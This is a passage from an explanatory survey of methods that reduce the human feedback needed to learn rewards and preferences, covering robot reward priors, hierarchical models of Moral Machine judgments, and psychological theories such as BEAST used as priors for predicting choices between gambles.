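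To measure the value of the assumptions, Koussios and colleagues then trained the same small set of weights in the same vision-language model on comparisons instead. They used the learning curves to count how many comparisons it took to match SAFT. They also measured how far each reward was from the true one, using a distance that ignores differences that don't affect the best behaviour.

| Task | Comparisons saved | Distance from true reward, before | After SAFT |
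|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 5,608 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| Driving a car up a hill | 670 | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Moving an arm to a target | 13,516 | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 8,755 | 0.296 | 0.261 |

The arm had the largest saving, although SAFT brought the reward only 9% closer to the truth there. A high number in the first column can therefore mean that comparisons are an inefficient way to learn the task, even if the assumptions improved the reward only slightly. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, each between two consecutive camera frames. A learner that chose its pairs well might have needed fewer comparisons. If a person had judged the frames, it might have needed more, since neighbouring frames look almost the same.

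Both learners had the vision-language model, so these savings come from adding symmetry and smoothness to it. Koussios and colleagues had already trained the model on the true reward, with between 100 and 4,320 updates depending on the task, until it could partly solve the task. They did this to make the starting points comparable across tasks, but a robot in a new home would have no true reward to train on. Without this preparation, the model failed to learn pole-balancing on its own but succeeded with SAFT.

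Varying the amount of preparation also showed how SAFT performed as the initial reward got worse. At first SAFT saved more comparisons, since there was more noise to remove. In most tasks there was a range in which the model failed alone but succeeded with SAFT. Below that range, it failed even with SAFT. Symmetry and smoothness make a reward consistent, but they contain no information about the goal, so they don't help a model that cannot interpret the scene. Cao and colleagues' robots could recover even from a reversed formula because comparisons do contain information about the goal.

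Someone has to find a suitable assumption for each task. Mirror images do not help with the car, because its reward depends on how far right it has driven. The arm is a poor fit for smoothness, since all positions at the same distance from the target are equally good. Training with the assumptions also took about twice as long, at 63 hours instead of 29 for the cube.

### Two hundred directions instead of thousands

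A designer who has neither a rough reward nor a pretrained model can still assume that the reward network has fewer important dimensions than weights. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, apply this idea to networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, which have 4,096 connections between those layers alone. Their method, PreferenceEKF, lets the weights move in only 200 directions:

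θ = Az + θ*

θ is the full list of weights, θ* is a fixed starting point, z is a list of 200 numbers to learn, and the matrix A converts z into changes to the weights. The method finds θ* and A by training the network briefly on a small set of comparisons and keeping the directions in which the weights moved most.

With only 200 unknowns, the learner can keep a full bell curve over them, including their correlations. After each answer it updates the curve, without needing to revisit earlier answers, using an extended Kalman filter. This method from navigation and signal processing treats the Bradley–Terry formula as a straight line near the current estimate. To choose the next question, the learner draws 100 networks from the curve and looks for the pair of clips whose comparison would give the most information about the weights.

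Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks, including running, solving mazes and twirling a pen, with 60 comparisons per task. They compared it with four other ways of tracking uncertainty in a network, including the common practice of training five networks and seeing where they disagree. Averaged over the tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted new comparisons at least as well as every other method, and it ran about five times as fast as the five networks. Sixty comparisons are too few to determine even 200 numbers, so both the initial bell curve over z and the restriction to 200 directions must have contributed.

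Several of their controls address other explanations for the gain. PreferenceEKF draws 100 networks where the common practice is five, but it remained the best when every method used five. It also matched or beat its rivals when all of them asked questions at random, so better questions do not account for the gain. The comparisons used to find the 200 directions are also feedback, and might have given the method an advantage. Zhou and Biyik report that random directions, which need no comparisons, often work well enough, and that on one task they caught up with the learned ones as the number of directions grew. The controls do not separate the effect of the restriction from that of the filter, because the rival methods differ from PreferenceEKF in both.

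The advantage in prediction made no visible difference to the robots' behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained robots on the learned rewards, all the methods led to similar performance, equal to or slightly below that of robots trained on the true reward. Sixty comparisons were apparently enough for any of the methods to produce a usable reward. The simulated judge in these experiments had a single, consistent reward function. On comparisons collected from a crowd of people, none of the methods predicted well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to disagreement among the people that a bell curve, with its single peak, cannot represent.

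## Moral judgments about self-driving cars

In most of the robot experiments, a program with a single consistent reward function answered the questions. People who judge moral dilemmas disagree with one another, and few will answer hundreds of questions. A system meant to learn one person's moral preferences therefore has to use other people's answers. Researchers can use a large public data set to test how much this helps and how the advantage changes as the number of judgments grows into the millions.

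### Thirteen dilemmas per visitor

The Moral Machine is a website that researchers at MIT and elsewhere opened in June 2016. It shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group, or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories.

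Each group contains one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes babies, pregnant women, doctors, executives, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats. Each session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: men against women, young against old, fit against large, high against low status, humans against pets, and more against fewer characters. The other dilemma is completely random. The site also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible designed dilemmas, so a visitor will almost never see the same one twice.

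On average, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, and the preferences for humans over pets and for larger groups were similarly strong. A prior that starts every new respondent at the average therefore contains a lot of information. Demographic details add little to it, since age, gender, education, income, politics and religion had only small effects on any of the preferences among the 492,921 respondents who filled in a survey. Countries differ more. Awad and colleagues found three clusters of countries, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan. A prior learned in Denmark could therefore start some way from a Japanese respondent's actual preferences.

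### From characters to moral principles

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built a hierarchical model for these data. It describes each outcome by 24 numbers. Twenty count the survivors of each character type, and the other four record circumstances, such as how many survivors were crossing on a red light. A fixed table of zeros and ones, A, converts these into 18 abstract features such as male, old, doctor, human and crossing illegally. For example, if two old men and an old woman survive after crossing on red, the 24 numbers include a 2 for old men, a 1 for old women and a 3 for red light, and the abstract feature "old" has the value 3.

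The reward of an outcome, which Kim and colleagues call its utility, is a weighted sum of the abstract features:

u(outcome) = w · (A × raw list)

The 18 weights in w are the respondent's "moral principles". The Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference in utility between swerving and staying into the probability that the respondent chooses to swerve.

Going from 24 features to 18 removes only a quarter of the unknowns, so by the d/n rule it should reduce the number of judgments needed by about a quarter. The drawback is that being a doctor must then add the same amount to a man's value as to a woman's.

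The more ambitious assumption concerns how respondents resemble each other. Respondent i's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution for the group:

w_i ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here w_g is the group's average on each of the 18 features, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. The matrix Σ_g records how much members vary on each feature and how the features correlate. People who value babies highly probably value pregnant women highly too, so an answer to a dilemma about one is also evidence about the other. The learner estimates w_g and Σ_g from everyone's answers at once. Its group-level prior is close to uninformative, with averages centred on zero and a mild preference for weak correlations. Marketing researchers fit the same kind of model to shoppers.

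### What each benchmark leaves out

For the test, Kim and colleagues drew 10,000 respondents at random and kept the first 13 answers of each. They took samples of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 people, trained the model on each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. The training data ranged from 32 to 1,024 judgments. Eight answers are too few to determine one person's 18 weights, so anything the model gets right about an individual beyond those answers must come from the prior.

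They compared the full model with three simpler ones:

| Model | Features | Weights | Learns from other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 24 raw | One set for everybody | Yes |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 abstract | One set for everybody | Yes |
| Benchmark 3 | 18 abstract | A separate set for each person | No |
| Full model | 18 abstract | A set for each person, from a shared distribution | Yes |

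The difference between the first two benchmarks is the gain from abstraction. Comparing the full model with benchmark 2 gives the gain from individual weights, but only approximately, because benchmark 2 also lacks the correlations between features. Comparing the full model with benchmark 3 gives the gain from the group.

The full model and the first two benchmarks became more accurate as the number of respondents grew. Benchmark 3 did not, because other respondents' answers give it no information about the person it is predicting. The group prior therefore became more valuable as respondents were added, at least up to 128. This design could not show how many answers the prior saves each person, because every respondent gave exactly eight training answers and benchmark 3 was never tested with more. Measuring the saving would require varying the number of answers per person, and sessions of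 13 leave little room to do so.

The method also requires answers from the rest of the group. With 128 respondents, it supplements each person's eight answers with 1,016 from other people. Collecting that many is practical for a website with millions of visitors, but much less so for a hospital that wants to learn the preferences of five patients.

Kim and colleagues also looked at response time, a kind of feedback that requires no extra effort from respondents. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans, people answered faster when the model was more certain of their choice. A quick answer therefore suggests a large difference in reward between the options, which the choice alone does not reveal. Their model did not yet use response times, but they proposed adding them so that the learner would need fewer answers.

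The first published work to use the Moral Machine data did not use a group prior. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) fitted a separate linear model to each of 1.3 million voters, with about 14 comparisons per voter, and then combined the models into one to make collective decisions. Many errors in the individual models should cancel out in the combination, so they matter less for a collective decision than for a system that has to act for one particular person.

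### When the population has a different shape

Kim and colleagues assumed that people vary around the group along a bell curve. In *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, Sivill (2019) doubted that they had chosen this curve for any reason but convenience. Sivill rebuilt their model for a German study in which people drove a car in virtual reality and had to choose which lane to drive into. The rebuilt model needed only six features and predicted 82% of decisions correctly. Its accuracy was highest when the prior no longer favoured weak correlations, and rose significantly when the prior allowed people to differ more widely from the group.

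Making the prior more specific to each person also improved accuracy. The German participants had rated how much they agreed with general moral statements, for example that protecting oneself comes before protecting others. Sivill moved the centre of each person's prior halfway from the group average to these ratings. Accuracy reached 85.5%, the highest of any version, but varied considerably between splits of the data. The ratings are also feedback, so the result is partly about which questions to ask.

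*Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger, 2020) used simulated respondents, which let the researchers make the prior wrong by a known amount. The moral weights followed a bell curve in one population and were skewed in five others, with the same averages and correlations. The researchers gave the hierarchical model the true averages and correlations, so its prior could be wrong only about the shape of the distribution. They compared it with a learner that had no prior and used only the respondent's own eight answers, and with a neural network trained on eight answers from each of up to 2,000 other respondents.

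The hierarchical model beat the learner without a prior in every population, including the most skewed one. A prior with the right centre and the wrong shape was still much better than none. But the network trained on all 2,000 respondents did better than the hierarchical model when the weights were skewed, even though it wasn't personalised. Wiedeman and colleagues tried adjusting it to each person's eight answers, found no significant benefit and dropped the step. With 16,000 judgments from other people, a flexible model of the average respondent could beat a personal model with a misspecified prior.

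### Twenty-two weights against three thousand

On the real data, whether the structured or the flexible learner does better depends on the sample size. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15.2 million judgments in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their structured learner, the Hybrid model, has 22 weights. Twenty are the values of the characters, which the model adds up for each side. The other two are penalties, one for saving a side when that requires the car to swerve and one for pedestrians crossing illegally. The flexible learner is a neural network with three layers of 32 units and more than 3,000 parameters.

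The Hybrid model and the network receive the same description of the dilemma. But the Hybrid model assumes that a girl on the left is worth as much as a girl on the right, that values add up, and that a penalty is the same whoever incurs it. The network has to learn whatever is true in these assumptions from the data.

With small samples, the Hybrid model predicted very well and the network poorly. With more data, the Hybrid model hardly improved, while the network kept improving and eventually overtook it. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers on 12.5 million judgments, reports that the network was ahead by the time it levelled off, above 100,000 judgments. A fifth of each sample was held out for testing, so the network needed about 80,000 training judgments to reach that point.

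A rough formula explains why such curves cross. Suppose that the structured model has d parameters and leaves out something real, which costs it a fixed error a, and that the flexible model has D parameters and leaves out nothing. By the d/n rule, with c standing for a constant:

structured error = a + c × d/n
flexible error = c × D/n

The two are equal at n = c × (D − d)/a, the number of judgments at which the flexible model catches up. This number grows as the structure gets less wrong. Halving a doubles it, and if a were zero, the flexible model would never catch up.

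The Hybrid model's structure saved up to about 80,000 judgments at the accuracy where the model levelled off, but it also kept the model from reaching any higher accuracy. For example, the Hybrid model cannot learn from any number of judgments that the penalty for jaywalking depends on who is walking, because it has no weight for that.

Kim and colleagues stopped their experiment at 1,024 training judgments, far short of the crossing, so they could have found structure useful or useless but could not have seen it become a handicap.

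### Using the network to repair the simple model

With all the data, the Hybrid model predicted 75.6% of judgments correctly and the network 76.8%. Agrawal and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned that explained the 1.2-point difference, and whether they could write it down.

The obvious way to improve a model is to look up where it disagrees most with the data. With millions of judgments this works badly, for a reason that one line of algebra makes clear:

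average (data − model)² = average (truth − model)² + noise variance

When predictions are compared with responses across many dilemmas, the largest disagreements will mostly be anomalies in the data. In the largest, 99.4% of 649 respondents supposedly chose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats, while the Hybrid model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. The observed figure in 44 similar dilemmas was between 11% and 26%, so the 99.4% result was anomalous.

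Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked for the dilemmas where the Hybrid model disagreed most with the network. The network was trained on all the similar dilemmas, so it smooths out unusual results. It becomes a better guide than the raw data once its errors are smaller than the noise in that data. That point can't be observed directly, so they took the crossing of the two curves as a sign that they had reached it.

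Many of the largest disagreements involved a person crossing illegally on one side and an animal crossing legally on the other. In one of them, from the earlier paper, the car must either hit a pregnant woman who is jaywalking or swerve and kill a cat. About 78% of respondents saved the woman. The network predicted 80%. The simple model predicted 41%, because its penalties for jaywalking and for swerving added up to more than the difference in value it assigned to a woman and a cat. People evidently give the traffic light much less weight once they see that the choice is between a human and an animal.

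So Agrawal and colleagues gave the model a feature for humans versus animals. Another group of errors suggested one for old versus young. The site's designers had built these two contrasts and four others into the dilemmas, and Agrawal and colleagues added all six to the model. In later rounds they added contrasts between pregnant women or doctors and other people, split the age contrast into finer ones, and let each contrast interact with the crossing signal and the direction of the car.

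| Model | Judgments predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two penalties only | 63.0% |
| Character values only | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way interactions | 76.4% |
| With three-way interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

On a second measure, which scores how well a model ranks dilemmas by the likely answer, the network still scored slightly higher, 0.833 against 0.830. The repaired model has about 210 weights, nearly ten times the Hybrid's 22, so by the d/n rule it needs nearly ten times the data to estimate them equally well. With a few hundred judgments, the original Hybrid would probably still be the better choice.

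Adding parameters without knowing which ones to add helped much less. Agrawal and colleagues also started with 1,562 features, including every two-way and three-way interaction of the original inputs, and used a statistical procedure to discard those that made no difference. The resulting model never exceeded 75.9%, slightly below the result from six well-chosen features. A contrast such as old against young depends on all the characters in a dilemma, so combinations of two or three characters do not capture it.

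They also gave the network the six contrasts. This prior information made the network more accurate when it had little data, but made no difference when it had a lot, because the network had already learned the contrasts from the data. Pretraining a network on a psychological theory's predictions is another way to supply such information early.

### Three effects in new experiments

Patterns that researchers find by searching through errors may be due to chance in one data set. Agrawal and colleagues therefore picked three of their patterns, registered their predictions in advance and recruited about 2,000 paid participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

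First, participants favored humans over animals less strongly when the human was a criminal. In a choice between a person and a dog, they saved a criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

Another effect concerned children who jaywalk. If the values of individual lives add up, adding one adult to both sides of a dilemma should not change people's choices. But on the website, respondents saved a jaywalking boy from a car heading towards him in 64% of cases, and a jaywalking boy with an adult in only 52%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who break the rules when no adult is there to know better. In the new experiment, three of the four differences they had predicted were significant, as was one of eight comparisons where they had predicted no difference. However,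 their supplementary table lists the percentages in the opposite order, as if the adult's presence had made people more likely to save the child. Swapped column labels seem the most likely explanation, but the discrepancy makes this effect less certain than the other two.

The last pattern appears when there is no crossing signal, so nobody knows who is in the right. When the car was heading for a woman and a man was on the other side, participants saved her in 55% of cases, close to the 50% midpoint between the rates for an innocent and a guilty woman. When the car was heading for the man, they saved him in 14% of cases, well below his midpoint of 25%. The same happened with athletes and large people, and all eight predictions held.

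### Whose judgments these are

The Hybrid model and the network in the crossover both give the same prediction for everybody who sees a given dilemma. Agrawal and colleagues put the ceiling for such predictions at about 80%, the accuracy of looking up the majority answer to each dilemma. A model with personal weights, like that of Kim and colleagues, could in principle exceed it. Structure of this kind stops helping us learn what a population thinks at a sample size that a popular website can reach. But nobody will ever collect 80,000 judgments from one person, and there is no sign that the group prior would ever stop being useful for learning what one respondent thinks.

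The respondents were volunteers, whom Awad and colleagues describe as probably similar to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who take an interest in driverless cars. They warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive. Sivill asks whether people take a game seriously, and what they do when bored. The paid experiments allow a comparison. When the car was heading for a criminal crossing legally, with a dog on the other side, website visitors saved the criminal in 50% of cases and paid participants in 65%. For a jaywalking criminal, the figures were 37% and 63%. A prior learned from the website would have ranked criminals and other people correctly for the paid participants, but some of its probabilities would have been off by 26 percentage points.

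The dilemmas are also much simpler than real traffic situations, because everyone's age and occupation are certain, and so is who will die. The designers built in the contrasts that fixed the Hybrid model, so those contrasts may partly reflect how people read these particular cartoons. When Sivill applied the model of Kim and colleagues to 20 more varied dilemmas, which included coma patients and bear attacks, there was no obvious list of features to use. Accuracy rose as the list grew to seven features and then fell, and the model could not be fitted with eleven.

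Accuracy in these studies measures how well a model predicts people's choices, not whether those choices are good. The weights that make a model accurate include a low value for criminals and a lower value for men than for women. In 2017 a German government commission proposed that self-driving cars should not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, which directly conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the data. Collecting more judgments would allow a more precise estimate of that preference, but it would not help determine whether the commission was right.

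## Choices between gambles with psychological theory as the prior

The simple model of moral judgments reduced the feedback needed at first but later limited accuracy, because its assumptions were built into its structure. Research on gambles offers a way to start from a theory and still move away from it. Psychologists have spent decades developing a detailed theory of how people choose between gambles, and a data set of 13,006 problems is large enough to show how long that theory stays useful.

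### What the learner has to predict

Most people would rather take nothing than toss a coin to win or lose $100, although both options are worth $0 on average. A typical problem in this research offers two gambles, A and B, each a list of payoffs and their probabilities. The learner predicts the share of people who choose A. If it predicts 60% and the true share is 70%, the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. Researchers average the squared error over many problems and often multiply it by 100. On that scale, an error of 1 means a typical miss of ten percentage points, and an error of 4 means twenty.

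The oldest theory is that people choose the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average payoff weighted by probability. Expected utility theory replaces each payoff with its subjective value. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, also replaces each probability with a subjective weight. BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) works differently. In this model, a person picks A when

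(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's expected value, and e is random noise. ST is the average result of a few mental simulations of the gamble, some of them biased. The biases are toward expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, focusing more on whether a payoff is a gain or a loss than on its size, and avoiding the option that will probably pay less.

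Suppose A pays $3 for sure, and B pays $32 with a probability of 10% and otherwise nothing. B has a slightly higher expected value, $3.20, and someone who treats its two outcomes as equally likely would value it at $16. But A has the better worst case, and choosing it is less likely to lead to regret because it pays more nine times out of ten. BEAST simulates thousands of people who differ in the strength of these tendencies and uses the share who choose A as its prediction.

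### Two competitions

In 2015 researchers published people's choices in 90 problems, each a choice between two gambles, and invited others to predict the choices in a further set. Psychological models tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, attribute this to the small sample. Describing each problem takes eleven numbers, and 90 examples are not many for learning how those numbers interact.

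A second competition, in 2018, provided 210 problems for training and 60 for testing. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report that 19 of the 20 entries used some behavioural theory and that the one without any came 16th. Each entry's score was the number of people one would have to observe on a problem before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the entry did. The winner scored 23.7, the best purely psychological model 22.7 and the theory-free entry 15.2. The winner's advantage over the theory-free entry was equivalent to observing eight or nine more people per problem, although the two also used different algorithms.

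The winning team gave its algorithm BEAST's predictions and 13 features that the organisers had derived by hand from BEAST's mechanisms. This works, but someone must first break the theory down into features, and there may be several ways to do that.

### Turning a theory into starting weights

Members of the same team found a method that needs no handmade features. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, proceeded as follows:

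1. They drew about 100,000 problems at random from the space of possible 2015 competition problems, leaving out any that the competition had used.
2. They ran BEAST on each problem and recorded the share it predicted.
3. They trained a neural network to reproduce these shares from the 12 numbers that describe a problem and the stage of the experiment, with a learning rate of 0.001.
4. They continued training on human choices with a learning rate of 0.000001.

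After step 3 the network is approximately a copy of BEAST. Step 4 uses a tiny learning rate, so each update moves the weights only slightly and the human data doesn't quickly erase what the network learned from BEAST. The starting weights act like the centre of a prior, as they did for Xu and colleagues' robots, but they come from a theory instead of other tasks.

For the 2018 competition, Bourgin and colleagues repeated the procedure with 85,000 problems and an updated BEAST. These are the errors, multiplied by 100:

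| Model | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on raw data | 7.39 | – |
| BEAST alone | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Best earlier ensemble, with BEAST's features and predictions | 0.70 | – |
| Network with BEAST as the prior | 0.53 | 0.48 |

On the 2015 data, the typical miss was 27 percentage points for the ordinary network and about 7 for the network with the prior. The prior does not account for all of this difference, because Bourgin and colleagues picked their network from about 20,000 configurations. The ensemble is a fairer comparison because it also used BEAST, and the network with the prior had 24% less error than the ensemble.

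The test sets were also small. When Bourgin and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 210 problems from a larger set, BEAST's error varied a lot from sample to sample. They also warn that researchers who keep reusing a published test set end up tuning their models to it.

### What the prior was worth

To get a firmer answer, Bourgin and colleagues collected choices13k, a data set of 242,879 judgments by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on 13,006 problems. Each judgment seems to be one person's run of about five choices on one problem, because *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) reports more than a million single decisions in the same data. Bourgin and colleagues set aside 80% of the problems for training and trained the same kind of network on increasing shares of them, starting either from random weights or from BEAST. They did this ten times with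 different splits.

| Share of training set | Problems | Judgments, approx. | Error without prior | Error with prior | Difference | Data worth in problems, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 | 1,900 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 650–1,000 |
| 4% | 416 | 7,800 | 2.0 | 1.38 | 0.6 | 800–1,600 |
| 25% | 2,601 | 48,600 | – | – | 0.09 | 900–1,500 |
| 50% | 5,202 | 97,200 | – | – | 0.03 | 650–1,300 |
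| 75% | 7,804 | 145,700 | – | – | 0.02 | 700–1,700 |
| 100% | 10,405 | 194,300 | 0.947 | 0.945 | 0.002 | 100–250 |

Bourgin and colleagues report the error without the prior at only three sample sizes, and their wording leaves some doubt about the 2.0. The last column therefore depends on how the rest of the curve is estimated. One end of each range comes from straight lines on logarithmic axes, and the other from the curve 0.82 + 77/n^0.69, where n is the number of problems. Neither method accounts for random variation between the ten runs, so the ranges are rough estimates.

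A network without the prior would need seven to ten times as many problems to match a network with the prior trained on 104, but only 9% to 22% more to match one trained on 7,804. The number of problems saved shows no clear trend between these points, even though the gain in accuracy falls by a factor of about 25 between 1% and 25% of the data. In this respect the prior is more like the twenty-dollar guess in the train example than an assumption that removes unknowns. With the full set, the difference in error is so small that the prior may not help at all.

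The psychological prior saved little money. Each participant received $0.75 for 20 problems, plus a small bonus, so collecting another 650 to 1,700 problems would have cost roughly $450 to $1,200 in basic pay. BEAST took years of research, and its developers had fitted its parameters to the 90 training problems of 2015. Building such a theory just to save a thousand dollars would not be worthwhile, but using an existing one costs almost nothing. The method should be more valuable for decisions that are expensive to observe, if a good theory of them exists.

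### Why training could correct the theory

BEAST makes systematic mistakes that a large data set reveals. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared models on 9,831 problems from the same collection effort. BEAST outperformed all the other models when trained on small amounts of data, but an unconstrained network did better with more data.

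This limit did not apply to the network with the BEAST prior, because the theory only set its starting weights. The network could still represent anything the randomly started network could. Cao and colleagues' robots, by contrast, had a hard limit on how far they could correct a rough reward. The two networks performed equally well on the full data set, so the weights could evidently move far enough from their BEAST starting values, even at a learning rate as low as 0.000001.

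Bourgin and colleagues leave open how good the theory has to be, and whether expected utility or prospect theory would do as a prior. Plonsky and colleagues had already studied a related question. They gave the predictions of five models, one model at a time, to a random forest, an algorithm that averages many decision trees. The forest learned from 182 problems, all without feedback.

| Theory | Error alone | Error as an input to the forest |
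|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Prospect theory with random choice | 1.98 | 1.90 |
| Prospect theory without random choice | 14.06 | 2.32 |
| Decision by sampling | 4.34 | 3.11 |
| Priority heuristic | 23.78 | 3.75 |

The forest corrected most of the worst theory's error, but the remaining error was still four times its error with BEAST. A theory's usefulness to the forest depends on how well it distinguishes between problems. Plonsky and colleagues point out that BEAST's predictions would be just as useful to a forest if they were reversed, with 30% in place of 70%. A reversed reward formula did so little harm to Cao and colleagues' robots for the same reason.

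### Problems the theory had already covered

The choices13k experiment tested the prior under nearly ideal conditions. Bourgin and colleagues sampled its problems from the same 100,000 synthetic problems they used to pretrain the network. Before any training on human choices, the network had therefore been trained on every test problem, labelled with BEAST's prediction. So the experiment cannot show how the prior performs on unfamiliar kinds of gamble, although the overlap did not leak people's answers.

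In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) studied choices further from those BEAST was designed to predict. They described the options in 1,000 pairs of gambles in words, for example as consistent but unable to offer surprisingly high rewards. About 31 people chose between each pair. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 900 of these problems, had an error of 1.21 on the other 100. Adding 20,000 numerical problems labelled by BEAST to the training data barely changed the error, which was 1.23. Adding 935 numerical problems with real human choices reduced it to 1.10.

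So choices about numbers do contain information about choices described in words, but BEAST's imitations of those choices did not provide it, possibly because GPT-4o already has a strong prior from its training on text. On numerical gambles, however, theory still gave an advantage. When both models were trained on the same 935 problems, the error was 0.94 for BEAST-GB, the winner of the 2018 competition, and 1.04 for GPT-4o.

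Simulated people can also make a structured model look better than it is. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) tested a model with assumptions about how people simplify information before deciding. In tests on simulated decision-makers with 10 to 100 training examples, the model needed fewer examples than its rivals to become accurate. On real participants, it only matched logistic regression, a standard method without those assumptions.

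### Theory in larger samples

Peterson and colleagues also used theory to restrict what a network could learn. One version could learn any utility function but had to combine utilities according to expected utility theory. It needed only a quarter of the data to find a function that beat every one proposed by human researchers. It predicted the majority choice in 81.4% of problems, and a version restricted by prospect theory reached 82.3%. The unconstrained network reached 84.8%, mainly because how people value one gamble depends on the other gamble.

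A partly constrained model did almost as well as the unconstrained network with less data. It has two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, and it learns which mixture to use for which problems. It predicted 84.2% of majority choices correctly, and its squared error was as low as the unconstrained network's. As with the repaired model of moral judgments, researchers used a flexible learner and a large sample to find which structure was missing.

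Sample size can change which theory seems right. Cumulative prospect theory, a later and more popular version of prospect theory, did better than the original when given as much data as earlier experiments had, but slightly worse when given more. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small samples may have kept psychological theories simple. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) describes an automated search through formulas that had enough data, in choices13k, to rediscover both expected utility and prospect theory.

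Theory may also remain useful for longer than the curves of Bourgin and colleagues suggest. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) found that BEAST-GB predicted better than neural networks trained on extensive data, even where BEAST alone did poorly. BEAST-GB receives BEAST's prediction as an input for every problem, whereas the influence of a theory that only sets starting weights can fade during training. The algorithms also differ, so this may not be the whole explanation.

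### Laboratory students and online workers

Some of what the networks learned from more data may have been how distracted people choose. The competitions used students in laboratories, while choices13k used online workers, who answered differently. A network that starts from BEAST and is trained on the 2015 laboratory choices has an error of 0.53 on laboratory test problems but 2.77 on choices13k problems.

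The groups differ most when one gamble dominates the other, meaning that for every amount of money it is at least as likely to pay that much or more, and for some amounts it is more likely. The share choosing the dominant gamble was usually between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online. The laboratory network's error on choices13k drops from about 2.7 to 1.5 if one assumes that 28% of the online workers guessed and that the others chose less decisively than the students.

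Random answers would explain this pattern more simply than a real taste for worse gambles. BEAST, which its developers tuned to laboratory choices, may therefore have predicted what the online workers wanted better than the learning curve suggests. On that curve, a network improves whenever its predictions move closer to the workers' actual choices, even careless ones. The estimate of 650 to 1,700 problems also applies only to these participants. After training on all of choices13k, networks that had started from BEAST still predicted the laboratory choices slightly better than those that had not, so the prior kept some benefit that no longer showed up in the original test.

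### Centaur

BEAST covers only gambles, but a language model can take the instructions for almost any experiment as input. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101. This dataset describes 160 psychological experiments in text form and includes 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people. The researchers kept the original weights fixed and trained only added weights, equal to 0.15% of the total.

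For people not in its training data, Centaur had a log-loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama before fine-tuning and 0.56 for the specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also did well on tasks outside its training data. One experiment had three options to explore, while Psych-101 had similar tasks with two options and with more than three. Centaur's log-loss on this experiment was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialised model.

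The prior here is mostly what Llama learned from text, and reward models for chatbots start from the same kind of prior. Its data worth for human choices is unknown, because a comparison with Llama before fine-tuning measures the value of the 10.7 million choices, not of the pretraining. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) repeats the fine-tuning on fourteen smaller models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. All fourteen are base models, and the paper cites evidence that training a base model to be an assistant makes its behaviour less like people's.

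Centaur can already reduce the amount of human feedback needed in new experiments. Agrawal and colleagues needed a flexible network trained on a huge data set to correct their model of moral judgments. Centaur filled the same role in a study where fewer than 100 people chose between products rated by experts. A simple model assumed that people count the favourable ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this model missed, and in all of them people sided with a better expert against the majority. A weighted mixture of the two rules then fitted the data as well as Centaur did. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes using recent versions of Centaur to generate synthetic choices for new experiments, much as Bourgin and colleagues generated synthetic choices with BEAST.

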